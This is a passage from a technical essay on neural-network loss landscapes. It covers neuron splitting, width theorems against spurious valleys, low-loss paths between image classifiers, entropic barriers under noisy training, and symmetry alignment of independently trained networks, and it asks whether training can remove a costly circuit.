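An extra neuron can turn an old bad minimum into a saddle. Take a neuron with weights $w$ and replace it with two copies of half the length. Since $[w\cdot x]_+ = 2\,[\tfrac12 w\cdot x]_+$, the network's output is unchanged, and so is the loss. Now push the copies apart by a small vector $\delta$:

$$\big[(\tfrac12 w+\delta)\cdot x\big]_+ + \big[(\tfrac12 w-\delta)\cdot x\big]_+ .$$

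For most inputs, both copies are active and the two changes cancel, or both are silent. Only near the boundary $w\cdot x=0$ can one copy be active while the other is silent, and there the pair produces slightly more output than the original neuron did. This helps if the network's output was too low in that region. To second order, the loss changes by a positive constant times the average of

$$r(x)\,(\delta\cdot x)^2$$

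over inputs on the boundary, where $r(x)$ is the network's output minus the target's. If the average is negative for some $\delta$, the duplicated setting is a saddle, and moving the copies apart in that direction lowers the loss.

The published weights of the six-neuron minimum are enough to calculate this average. It is negative in all five directions perpendicular to $w$ for the flipped neuron, and in at least one for each of the other neurons, so splitting any of the neurons creates a direction in which the loss decreases. This agrees with the experiments, in which no run with six target neurons and seven trained ones got stuck.

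However, a path down from one bad minimum may lead to another. In one run, a nine-neuron network trained on an eight-neuron target still ended in a bad minimum. Seven neurons had nearly learned their targets, and the other two both gave $x_8$ a negative weight, −0.19 and −0.49. This minimum looks much like the bad six-neuron one with the flipped neuron split in two, and its curvature is again positive in every direction.

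In most networks, training can also change how strongly each neuron feeds into the output, and this makes splitting more powerful. Suppose a neuron contributes $v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth function and $v$ an output weight. Two copies can share the output weight as $\alpha v$ and $(1-\alpha)v$ without changing the output, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If the copies' incoming weights then move apart in such a way that the first-order effects cancel, the loss changes by about

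$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,Q(\delta),$$

where $Q(\delta)$ is the average of $r(x)\,v\,\sigma''(w\cdot x)(\delta\cdot x)^2$. If $Q$ is negative for some $\delta$, splitting with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 opens a way down. If $Q$ is positive, $\alpha$ can slide past 1 at no cost, so that one copy overshoots and the other subtracts. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is then negative, which also opens a way down. Only if $Q$ is zero in every direction does this argument fail.

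The network doesn't need to start with a duplicate neuron, because an idle neuron, one whose output weight is zero, can become a duplicate. Its incoming weights can change without affecting the output until they match those of a working neuron, and the two can then share the working neuron's output weight. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, use the same moves to swap an idle neuron with a working one along a path on which the output never changes. One idle neuron is therefore usually enough to remove the barrier around a strict minimum, in that some path leads to a lower point without the loss rising, though the costly circuit may still be present at that point.

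### How much width rules out barriers altogether

General theorems go further and guarantee a route to a global minimum, but only for networks with far more neurons. Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if the layer has at least as many neurons as training examples. The result holds for any continuous activation function and any loss that is convex in the network's output.

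The proof constructs the path. List each hidden neuron's outputs on all $N$ training examples as a column of $N$ numbers.

1. If one neuron's column is a weighted sum of other neurons' columns, that neuron is redundant. Its output weight can move gradually to the others and reach zero, while the network's output on every training example stays the same.
2. The neuron is now idle, so its incoming weights can change freely. Move them until its column is no longer a combination of the others.
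3. Repeat until the columns are as varied as the neuron function and the data allow. Some choice of output weights now gives the lowest loss that any network of this kind can reach. Slide the output weights there in a straight line. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises on the way.

The path may leave a circuit's neurons in place and change only how the network uses them, so a barrier to removing that circuit could remain. No such barrier can exist if the network has a stronger property, that every sublevel set (the set of all settings with loss at or below a given level) is connected. The present setting and any better setting without the circuit both lie in the sublevel set at the present loss, so some path joins them without rising above that loss. The path barrier $P$ is therefore zero for every costly circuit in the network.

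*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves this property for deep networks whose first hidden layer has at least $2N$ neurons and whose later layers get steadily narrower. The proof covers neurons such as the leaky ReLU, which passes negative inputs at a reduced slope instead of blocking them. For the ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs $2N$ neurons. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work lowered the first-layer requirement to $N+1$, which is the smallest width that works for networks with a single hidden layer, since the sublevel sets can be disconnected at width $N$.

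With fewer neurons than examples, there is no such guarantee. Venturi and colleagues also proved that for any width and any barrier height, and for common activation functions including the ReLU, some data produce a spurious valley with a barrier at least that high. This doesn't contradict their first theorem, which requires enough neurons for a fixed number of examples, because here the data are chosen after the width is fixed.

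These are worst cases. For more typical data, the same paper shows that if a ReLU network starts with random incoming weights, there is very probably a path to near the best possible loss along which the loss never rises. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the width. Spurious valleys can still exist, but mostly at low loss. The traps that Safran and Shamir found are consistent with this, with average losses between 0.02 and 0.033 at every size with equal numbers of neurons. A barrier could therefore protect a circuit more easily if the circuit adds only a little to the loss.

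None of these theorems includes a penalty on weight size. With such a penalty, giving an idle neuron new incoming weights can increase the loss. A wide network trained this way could therefore have barriers that the theorems rule out in the unpenalized case, though they may be very low, as in the earlier example of three weights in a row.

### Networks that can spare half their neurons

Most trained networks have far fewer neurons in each layer than training examples, so Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, looked for a property of the trained networks themselves that would guarantee a low-loss path. Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. A trained network is $\epsilon$-dropout stable if at least half the neurons in each layer can be switched off, and the outputs of the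 rest rescaled, without raising the loss by more than $\epsilon$. The same must hold when the removal starts at any later layer and leaves the earlier ones whole. Only one suitable choice of neurons has to exist, and the network need not have been trained with dropout.

Any two dropout-stable networks of the same design are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than $\epsilon$. The path first compresses one network into half of its neurons. It then builds a compressed version of the other network in the free half and shifts the output weights from the first half to the second. If the second network has lower loss and lacks the circuit, the barrier to removing the circuit is at most $\epsilon$. This partly answers the objection about shared weights in the exchange on grokking, because a network that needs only half its neurons has room for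 the replacement to form separately.

The researchers tested the idea on image classifiers and found that small networks trained without dropout on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were fairly dropout stable. They also tested two larger networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The training loss stayed fairly low along the constructed path between these two networks, but on the straight line between them the loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

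Networks trained without dropout often fail this condition. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, networks with two hidden layers needed about 2,000 neurons per layer to be dropout stable on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they were still far from it at 3,000. Low-loss paths existed anyway, because a weaker condition is enough. The group proved that the remaining half of a layer's neurons only has to support a good answer after the layers above it are retrained, not after rescaling alone. Networks with about 200 neurons per layer on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10 met this weaker condition. A related theorem requires only about $\sqrt N$ neurons in each of the last two hidden layers, provided that the layers' outputs are varied enough. It applies to particular pairs of networks, not the whole landscape, so it can't rule out a barrier around some unusual circuit.

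Spare neurons alone do not always remove loss barriers. For any chosen width, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset that two neurons can fit perfectly, but on which a network of that width has separate global minima with no path of constant loss between them. A circuit at one of these minima could not change into its counterpart at the other without the loss first rising. However, neither circuit would add to the loss, because both minima have the lowest loss possible.

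### The argument that high-dimensional landscapes have mostly saddles

An older argument suggests that bad minima should be rare in any large network. At a point of zero slope, the loss can curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss doesn't curve down in any direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of the loss curving up in every direction would be about 1 in $10^{301}$ for a network with 1,000 weights, so almost every point of zero slope would be a saddle.

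Dauphin and colleagues made a more careful version of this case in 2014. They found in experiments that points of zero slope in network landscapes behave much like those of random surfaces in many dimensions, according to the summary in Petzka and Sminchisescu's *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2021). Choromanska and colleagues added a theoretical link in 2015, which implies that local minima very probably have a loss close to that of the global minimum. Petzka and Sminchisescu object that the link needs strong assumptions about the network that do not exactly hold.

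The coin-toss version fails badly on Safran and Shamir's networks. With 20 neurons and 20 inputs there are 400 weights, so the estimated chance of a minimum is about 1 in $10^{120}$. Yet 94% of the runs ended at a point where the loss curves upward in all 400 directions, and the share rose with the number of weights. The curvatures are not independent, because they all come from the same few neurons and a highly symmetric target. Counting points is also a poor guide to where training ends, since descent tends to leave saddles and stay at minima. The claim about loss values fits these networks better. A network that always output the 20-neuron target's average value would have a loss of about 3.4, and the bad minima average 0.033, around 1% of that.

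### From twenty neurons to a language model

Large language models are far narrower than the strongest theorems require. Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons in the widest part of each layer and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. If each token it predicts counts as one example, a layer would have to be about 290 million times wider to match the number of examples, $N$. Even $\sqrt N$ is almost 4 million, 74 times the actual width. The theorems also concern plain layered networks, whereas language models are transformers, which mix information between tokens and add each layer's output to its input.

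A network narrower than these widths doesn't necessarily have barriers. Except for networks with one hidden layer, nobody in this line of work has shown that the required widths are the smallest possible, and Nguyen and colleagues ask whether far fewer neurons might suffice in deep networks. Safran and Shamir's loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite width meets the condition based on the number of examples, yet two extra neurons were enough in every run. The number of neurons beyond what the task needs may matter more than the number of examples. Nobody knows how many neurons language modeling needs, so it is also unclear how many extra neurons a large model has.

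Even where a theorem rules out spurious valleys, descent may not find a path to lower loss. Nguyen points out that saddles and a bad starting point can still delay it or, in the worst case, stop it permanently. The paths in the proofs also include long flat stretches, where descent can stall.

Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that such traps exist in networks of any width whose neurons use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. The traps are connected regions of bad local minima that the weights can leave without the loss rising. The split neuron can show how this happens. Suppose $Q$ is positive in every direction and $\alpha$ starts at 0.5. Descent brings the two copies back together, after which the loss no longer depends on $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ stops moving. The exit lies beyond $\alpha=1$, across completely flat ground. Petzka and Sminchisescu expect the noise in SGD to carry the weights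 out eventually, and think that sensible starting weights make such traps unlikely. They also found that in deeper layers, the construction that produces these minima more often produces saddles.

### Cost, routes and persistence in the six-neuron network

The roundabout circuit for $x_1$ raises the training loss from zero to 0.025. The proof concerns the same loss that descent lowered. The extra loss is small, and so are the losses at the other bad minima.

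The proof shows that the loss is higher everywhere on a sphere around the minimum, so every path out must climb, but it gives no useful estimate of how far. On the straight line from the minimum to the weights where each neuron has learned its own target, the exact formula gives a peak loss of about 0.088. The barrier is therefore at most about 0.063 above the loss at the minimum, and a curved path might have a much lower peak. With a seventh neuron, the weights can leave this minimum without the loss rising.

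Once plain gradient descent has settled at the minimum, it never removes the circuit. Safran and Shamir's runs had no minibatch noise, so they can't be used to estimate how long SGD would take to escape. With two extra neurons, every run started from random weights and none ended in a bad minimum, so the experiments did not test whether adding neurons to a network that is already stuck would lead it to zero loss. The splitting calculation answers only the first step of that question.

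## Image classifiers joined by curved low-loss paths

Safran and Shamir's bad minima occur in networks of about twenty neurons or fewer. In 2018, two groups independently studied image classifiers, some with a million weights or more: Draxler and colleagues, and Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. Both groups trained copies of the same design from different random starting weights. The loss could climb to the level of an untrained network on the straight line between two copies, but it barely rose along a suitably curved path. Draxler and colleagues proposed that trained networks all lie in one connected region of low loss, rather than at the bottoms of separate valleys, as researchers had usually pictured them.

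### How a search bends the straight line

Draxler and colleagues used AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), a method from chemistry. It represents the path between two trained networks, which stay fixed, as a chain of complete networks called pivots.

1. Place a few pivots at equal distances along the straight line.
2. At each pivot, compute the gradient of the loss and discard the part that points along the chain. Move the pivot downhill using what remains. Without this correction, pivots near the top would slide towards the two ends, and the highest stretch of the path would have no pivots on it.
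3. Space the pivots out evenly again, and repeat.
4. After each round, measure the loss at nine points between every two neighboring pivots, and insert a new pivot wherever the loss bulges well above the values on either side.

The full search takes 14 rounds and uses about as much compute as training the network once. In a typical search on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the first four rounds cut the highest loss on the path to a fifth of its initial value. The first round at a lower learning rate then halved it.

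AutoNEB can find a poor path when a better one exists, so Draxler and colleagues replaced the worst direct paths with detours. If they had a low-loss path from network A to network B and another from B to C, they joined the two to connect A to C. The highest loss on the joined path was the higher of the two paths' peaks. The peak heights they published are those that remained after these replacements.

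Garipov and colleagues used a simpler search with a single adjustable network $\theta$, which pulls the path into a curve between the trained networks $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2 .$$

At each step, the program picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network at $\gamma(t)$ and uses the gradient to adjust $\theta$. Over many steps this lowers the average loss along the curve. A curve with a low average loss could still have a narrow spike, so the researchers also measured the loss at 121 evenly spaced points. Two straight segments joined at one bend worked nearly as well as the smooth curve.

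### Barrier heights before and after

The table gives the peak losses that Garipov and colleagues measured, including the penalty on weight size. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes instead of ten.

| Network | Images | Loss at the ends | Peak on the straight line | Peak on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 |
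| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the network at the worst point on the straight line is about as bad as an untrained one. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the network at that point misclassified 90% of the test images, which is no better than guessing.

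Draxler and colleagues reported losses without the weight penalty. On CIFAR-10, the loss rose on average from 0.016 at the ends of the path to 0.032 at the peak for ResNet-20, and from 0.0005 to 0.0026 for a 100-layer DenseNet. The rises were larger for shallow networks and on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, where the loss of ResNet-56 went from 0.043 to 0.298. The phrase "essentially no barriers" in the paper's title therefore holds relative to the loss of an untrained network, not the loss at the ends. Peaks generally got lower as networks got wider and deeper. ResNet-56 was an exception, with higher peaks than the shallower ResNet-44 on both datasets, though the search may have missed a lower path.

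The networks along these paths compute different functions. For the ResNets and DenseNets, the sets of test images that the two ends misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues also averaged the predictions of one end with those of a network further along the curve. By 40% of the way along, this average made as few errors as an average of the two ends. If the networks had computed the same function with different weights, averaging their predictions could not have reduced errors. A large network can therefore change much of its computation while its training loss stays low. A costly circuit would need a similar path to disappear without the loss rising along the way.

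### A dispute over reliability, and other kinds of network

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, questioned both searches. They reported that a bug in Garipov's training script had confined it to networks that were close together. When they ran Draxler's program four times, the peaks ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, far above the published values. If the bug had this effect, Garipov's result is narrower but still holds, because the straight lines in the table crossed regions of very high loss and the curves avoided them. The failed reruns fit Draxler's warning that a single search can get stuck.

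The group's replacement method changes one network into the other a layer at a time, from input to output. It moves a layer slightly towards its counterpart in the target network, then rescales the layer's weights to restore their original spread, because averaging two unrelated sets of weights shrinks them. It then trains the whole network briefly to bring the loss back down. The researchers tested the method on three designs, including a small transformer for images, with at least ten pairs of networks for each, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 every time. With extra tuning, they kept it below 0.006 on a path between two ResNet-18 networks. The brief training leaves out the weight penalty, so these limits apply to the loss without it. Loss on new images sometimes rose along a path even though training loss did not.

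In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the layerwise method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. Moving all layers at once gave higher losses on both networks, so they chose an order to suit each design. In the diffusion model, they started with the outermost layers and moved matching layers on the input and output sides close together in the sequence. In NanoCLIP, they alternated between two blocks that process images and one layer that processes text. They also replaced plain SGD with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

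The training loss stayed below 0.04 along the diffusion model's path and at or below 0.09 along NanoCLIP's. AutoNEB, run on the same networks, found paths with peak losses of 0.17 and 6.69. Someone who had tried only AutoNEB on NanoCLIP might have reported a barrier more than 70 times as high as the worst point on the better path, even though that path existed. The evidence is limited because Yao and colleagues connected only one pair of networks of each kind, and the searches took 59 and 77 hours. Networks in the middle of the diffusion path also generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends, despite having about the same training loss.

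### From two good networks to a worse one and a better one

All these searches start from two networks that had already trained well, whereas protection concerns a network stuck with something worse. The results would carry over if all settings with loss at or below some level $\tau$ formed one connected region, as they provably do in some very wide networks. A network with loss $L$ below $\tau$ could then reach any better setting without its loss rising by more than $\tau-L$. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) conjecture that these settings are connected for a small transformer that has learned modular addition, with $\tau = 0.0015$. They joined independently trained copies by paths that stayed below this level, and repeated the experiment ten times.

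But a sample of successful networks can easily miss a rare bad minimum. Of Safran and Shamir's six-neuron runs, 3 in 1,000 ended at one. Ten pairs of such networks would include no bad minimum about 94% of the time, and every search for a low-loss path could then succeed even though a barrier exists. Researchers also choose which networks to connect, and they may leave out a network with a costly circuit if the circuit raises the loss enough that the network doesn't count as well trained.

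The searches also use information that training lacks. AutoNEB holds both ends of the path fixed, and the layerwise method moves each layer towards a known target. Gradient descent has no such target, and where the loss is flat, random noise is a poor way to reach one. One of Draxler's DenseNets has about a million weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random step moves only about a thousandth of its length in any particular direction.

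*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* traced paths from worse networks to a better one on a very small scale, between local minima and a global minimum of a network with 136 weights. It found the flat stretch and late drop described earlier, but only at the points the search computed. The loss was much higher on the straight segments between those points, because the valleys are narrow and curved. The search therefore didn't establish a continuous low-loss path, though the high loss between points doesn't establish that there is a barrier.

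### How noise can push weights back along a level path

Suppose a level path does lead out of a worse state. An entropic barrier may still keep noisy training from following it, according to Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. A simple valley shows how steepening sides produce such a barrier. Let $y$ be the position along the valley floor and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two directions up its walls. The loss is

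$$V(x_1,x_2,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,(x_1^2+x_2^2),$$

where $g(y)$ is the steepness, or more exactly the curvature, of the walls. The floor is at $x_1=x_2=0$ and has zero loss for every $y$, so descent without noise has no reason to move along it.

Noise repeatedly moves the weights slightly up the valley walls. Away from the valley floor, the loss is lower where the walls are less steep, so the gradient pushes the weights back along the valley toward those parts. The size of this push can be derived in four steps.

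1. Treat training as steady movement down the gradient plus random kicks, with effective temperature $T$. At a fixed $y$, each $x_i$ then fluctuates around zero with an average square of $T/g(y)$. Steeper walls allow smaller excursions.
2. The force along the valley is the downhill slope in $y$, which equals $-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$.
3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ fluctuate much faster than $y$ changes, their squares can be replaced by their averages. The force becomes $-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\cdot 2T/g(y)=-T\,g'(y)/g(y)$.
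4. This is the force that a sloping floor of height
$$V_{\mathrm{eff}}(y)=T\ln g(y)$$
would exert.

The weights therefore behave as if the valley's level floor rose wherever the walls get steeper. Di Carlo and colleagues give the same formula for a valley with only one steep direction, but their derivation drops a factor of ½. One steep direction contributes $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g$, so two equal ones are needed to give $T\ln g$. The correction changes the strength of the effect but not which way it pushes the weights.

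Suppose $g$ rises from 1 at the end of the path to 100 in the middle, and $T=0.01$. The effective height of the middle is then $0.01\times\ln 100\approx 0.046$, even though the loss there is still zero. In the long run, the weights spend a hundred times as long on a short stretch at the end as on an equally short stretch in the middle. Large networks have many steep directions, and their effects add up. If the curvature doubles in each of 20 directions, the weights are about 1,000 times less likely to be in the middle than at the end.

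Noise affects an entropic barrier like this differently from a barrier in the loss. Halving the temperature $T$ can make the wait at a loss barrier more than a thousand times longer, as in the one-weight landscape. On a perfectly level floor, halving $T$ halves both the entropic barrier's effective height and the strength of the random kicks, so the hundredfold preference for the end stays the same and everything happens more slowly.

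If the loss is now 0.02 lower in the middle than at the end, and both the loss and $\ln g$ change steadily along the path, the middle is still effectively higher at $T=0.01$, by $0.046-0.02=0.026$, so noisy training tends to stay at the worse end. At $T=0.001$ the entropic part shrinks to 0.0046, and the weights move to the better setting in the middle. Noise can therefore preserve a costly circuit until the learning rate falls, even when the loss decreases steadily along a path away from it.

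### Networks released on a path between two classifiers

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They connected pairs of trained networks with AutoNEB and, along each path, estimated the largest curvature in any direction, the total over all directions, and many of the leading curvatures individually. All of these rose steeply away from the ends of the path. The loss didn't rise with them, and often fell between the end and the next pivot, then stayed roughly constant.

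Smaller weights may explain part of this increase. A Wide ResNet normalizes its signals, so shrinking a layer's weights can leave the function unchanged while making the loss more sensitive to a step of a given length. Halving such weights quadruples the curvature. AutoNEB starts from the straight line, where averaging shrinks the weights, and its final path may keep some of that shrinkage. Di Carlo and colleagues discuss similar rescaling and point out that SGD responds to the actual curvature, whatever its cause. The push would therefore be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how hard it is to replace one computation with another.

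To observe the push, the researchers placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified SGD that moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 ordinary steps. Projecting after every step would have removed the effect, because the weights need several steps to move up the walls before the steepness can influence them.

The networks drifted back towards the nearest end of the path, and those that started deeper in it took longer. As they neared that end, their loss rose from the slightly lower level of the interior to that of the trained network, although the slope of the loss alone would have pushed them the other way. Smaller batches and larger learning rates both sped up the return, even after the researchers adjusted for the larger steps. Both effects fit a force that grows with effective temperature.

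In a simple valley with a level floor, the return time should grow in proportion to batch size, but the measured times grew roughly exponentially. The slight uphill slope near the end may explain some of the difference, since the weaker noise of larger batches is less likely to push the weights up it. Adam and SGD with momentum returned faster than plain SGD. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to a stronger response to curvature, but momentum also moves the weights further with each update, which could explain part of the gain.

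The networks returned to the ends of the path only because the program kept putting them back on it. Under standard SGD, they left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore isolates a force and measures how it varies with noise, but doesn't show that ordinary training would bring a network back to where it started. The researchers describe a crossing as possible but extremely unlikely, though they did not time any unconstrained crossings. They also acknowledge that their methods sample only some of the many low-loss paths. AutoNEB minimizes loss without accounting for curvature, so a path with lower curvature could exist. However, they found a similar rise in curvature on straight paths between networks that had shared their early training, so the rise is less likely to be specific to AutoNEB.

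### Applying the three questions to image classifiers

**Does the component raise the training loss?** Nobody in these studies measured how much a particular circuit adds to the loss. A circuit cannot add more than the total loss, because removing it cannot bring the loss below zero. In Garipov's ResNet-158, that limit is 0.015, including the weight penalty. In Wide ResNet-16-4, the loss is lower inside the paths than at their ends, but these figures leave out the weight penalty that was used in training. With the penalty included, the ends may not be worse.

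Suppose a circuit is present in one ResNet-158 and absent from a slightly better one. The curve between the two networks limits the path barrier to about 0.007, whereas the straight line peaks at 2.6. At least one route between them therefore has no high barrier. A low barrier could still remain on every route, and it could be about half as large as the most that any circuit there could add to the loss. The entropic barrier in Wide ResNet-16-4 doesn't add to the path barrier, because the path barrier depends only on the loss.

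**Did ordinary training remove it, and how fast?** No experiment tested whether training removed a known costly circuit. Di Carlo and colleagues timed the networks' return to the ends of the path only under projection. When the networks trained freely, the team did not track which computations the networks kept after leaving the path, so even a network that moved far may have kept its circuits.

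## Independently trained networks aligned by symmetry

Loss along the straight lines between separately trained image classifiers rose to that of an untrained network, even though it stayed low along curved paths. Much of that rise comes from the order of the neurons. A hidden layer's neurons have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different positions, and averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated neurons. Symmetry alignment rewrites one network's weights to match the other's without changing its function. For two language models with a billion weights each, it cut the linear barrier from 4.60 to 0.23.

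### How averaging destroys two copies of one network

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons whose outputs add up to the absolute value of the input:

$$|x|=[x]_+ + [-x]_+ .$$

The two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both have an output weight of 1. Swapping them changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The same holds in any layer of a deeper network, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing connections when it moves. A layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{1166}$ possible orders.

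Averaging the two versions makes both incoming weights zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the loss is the squared error averaged over standard normal inputs, it is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 at the midpoint.

The loss also rises along every other path. The first neuron's weight must pass through zero to get from 1 to −1, and when it does, the other neuron can handle only the positive inputs or only the negative ones, so the loss is at least 0.5. This barrier does not protect the circuit, because the same circuit is present on both sides. A third, idle neuron removes the barrier, because it can replace each of the other two in turn while that neuron's weight changes.

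Reordering matters for protection because the path barrier $P$ allows any better endpoint that lacks the circuit. If a network qualifies, so does every reordered version of it. The straight line from the present weights to the best-matched version is one possible path, so the highest loss on it sets an upper limit on $P$.

### From a shared start to matched neurons

In 2020 Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies further on the same data in different random orders. Networks on the straight line between the finished copies' weights performed badly for all but the smallest classifier when the copies were split at the start of training, but performed well all along the line when the split came later. The change came within the first few percent of training for CIFAR-10 classifiers and about a fifth of the way through for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

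One explanation is that early training settles which neuron does what, so copies that split afterwards share that arrangement. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that loss barriers between networks with different random starts also come from differences in neuron order. If the networks are wide enough, some reordering of the neurons in one of them should very probably make the linear barrier small.

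The conjecture says that a good order exists, but not how to find it. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed several methods in 2022. One of them, weight matching, looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the two sets of weights closest together, by minimizing

$$\lVert\theta_a-\pi(\theta_b)\rVert^2 .$$

The algorithm matches neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights because they probably do similar jobs. Finding the best order for all layers at once is intractable, so it solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats. According to Ito and colleagues, matching sufficiently lowered the barrier between CIFAR-10 classifiers only when the networks were much wider than usual, 32 times for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16.

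Part of the barrier that remains after matching has a statistical cause, which Jordan and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose two matched neurons have outputs with the same variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\tfrac12\,s^2(1+\rho).$$

If the match is perfect, $\rho=1$ and the variance is unchanged. With $\rho=0.4$, 30% of the variance disappears. If ten layers in a row each lost 30%, less than 3% would remain, and the output would barely respond to the input. Jordan and colleagues rescaled the signal of each blended neuron to restore its variance, which lowered the barrier. Rescaling changes the weights, so the corrected blends lie on a slightly bent path instead of a straight line.

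### Very wide networks that need no matching

Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide classifiers can be averaged without alignment. They averaged pairs of independently trained networks and multiplied the output scores by a constant estimated on a fifth of the test images. On the remaining images, the barrier at the midpoint was 0.066 for VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width and 0.087 for ResNet-20 at 32 times. Weight matching raised the barriers to 0.177 and 0.173. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging hardly affected accuracy.

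The absolute-value network can illustrate why. Give it four neurons, and suppose that one trained version uses the first two and the other uses the last two. In the average, each neuron has half its incoming weight and half its output weight, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. Together the four neurons output $\tfrac12|x|$, and doubling the result restores $|x|$ exactly. More generally, if the blend takes a share $t$ of network $a$ and the rest from network $b$, the output of layer $\ell$ is

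$$t^{\ell}f^{a}_{\ell}(x)+(1-t)^{\ell}f^{b}_{\ell}(x).$$

The two networks run side by side at reduced strength. This works only if each network's weights produce almost nothing when applied to the other's signals. Ito and colleagues found that this condition holds better in wider networks, because most of the neurons in each network are nearly inactive. It also requires a strong penalty on weight size. Most of their experiments used a coefficient of 0.003, and the barriers were large at 0.0001.

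This result bears on an objection from the exchange about grokking, that one algorithm cannot gradually replace another unless the network already contains both. In Ito's wide classifiers, neither of the networks at the ends of the line needs to contain both computations. As the weights move along the line, the new computation grows in neurons that the old one barely uses, and the old one fades. The barrier can be low in this way even if the two networks don't share circuits. However, Ito and colleagues tested only fairly simple image datasets, using networks much wider than those used in ordinary practice.

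### Rotations and other symmetries of transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than plain layered networks, and reordering neurons alone leaves large barriers between independently trained transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used a broader set of changes that preserve the function a network computes. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each piece of its input. Attention heads move information between the pieces, and feed-forward layers process each piece separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

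- The neurons in a feed-forward layer can change order, as in simpler networks.
- The heads in an attention layer can also change order, because the layer adds up their outputs.
- Each head compares pieces of input through a product of two matrices, $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_KM^{-\top}$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. The matrices that carry information out of the head have the same freedom.
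- The whole residual stream can rotate. RMSNorm, a common operation that divides the list by its overall size, gives the same result in rotated coordinates. If each layer's reading weights undo the rotation and its writing weights apply it, the output stays the same.

Theus and colleagues started from weight matching and then adjusted the transformations by gradient descent. At each step of this "learned matching", the program blended the two networks, computed the blend's loss and changed the transformations to reduce that loss. The original networks' functions stayed fixed.

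For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching and 0.00 after learned matching. For two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the figures were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. When learned matching could reorder the residual coordinates but not rotate them, the barrier was 0.45 for the vision transformers and 1.58 for the language models, so rotation accounts for much of the improvement. The learned rotations mostly differed from the initial ones by less than 45 degrees, and the order of heads and neurons hardly changed. Two sets of weights can therefore be nearly aligned and still have a substantial barrier between them.

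In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) extended matching to networks in which a gate weights the outputs of several smaller networks, called experts. They proved that, apart from some special cases, the gate has only two symmetries. The experts can change order along with their gate scores, and every score can rise by the same amount. Raising the scores this way doesn't affect the linear barrier, so their algorithm matches the experts first and then the neurons inside each matched pair.

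In vision transformers with four experts, the matched order achieved, on average, at least 96% of the barrier reduction achieved by the best of the 24 possible orders. A poor order could leave the barrier almost as high as without alignment. But Tran and colleagues inserted the experts into a pretrained transformer and trained only those new parts from different random starts. Each pair of networks therefore shared most of its circuits before this training began, so these networks are weaker evidence than two trained entirely separately.

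### Barriers between billion-parameter models

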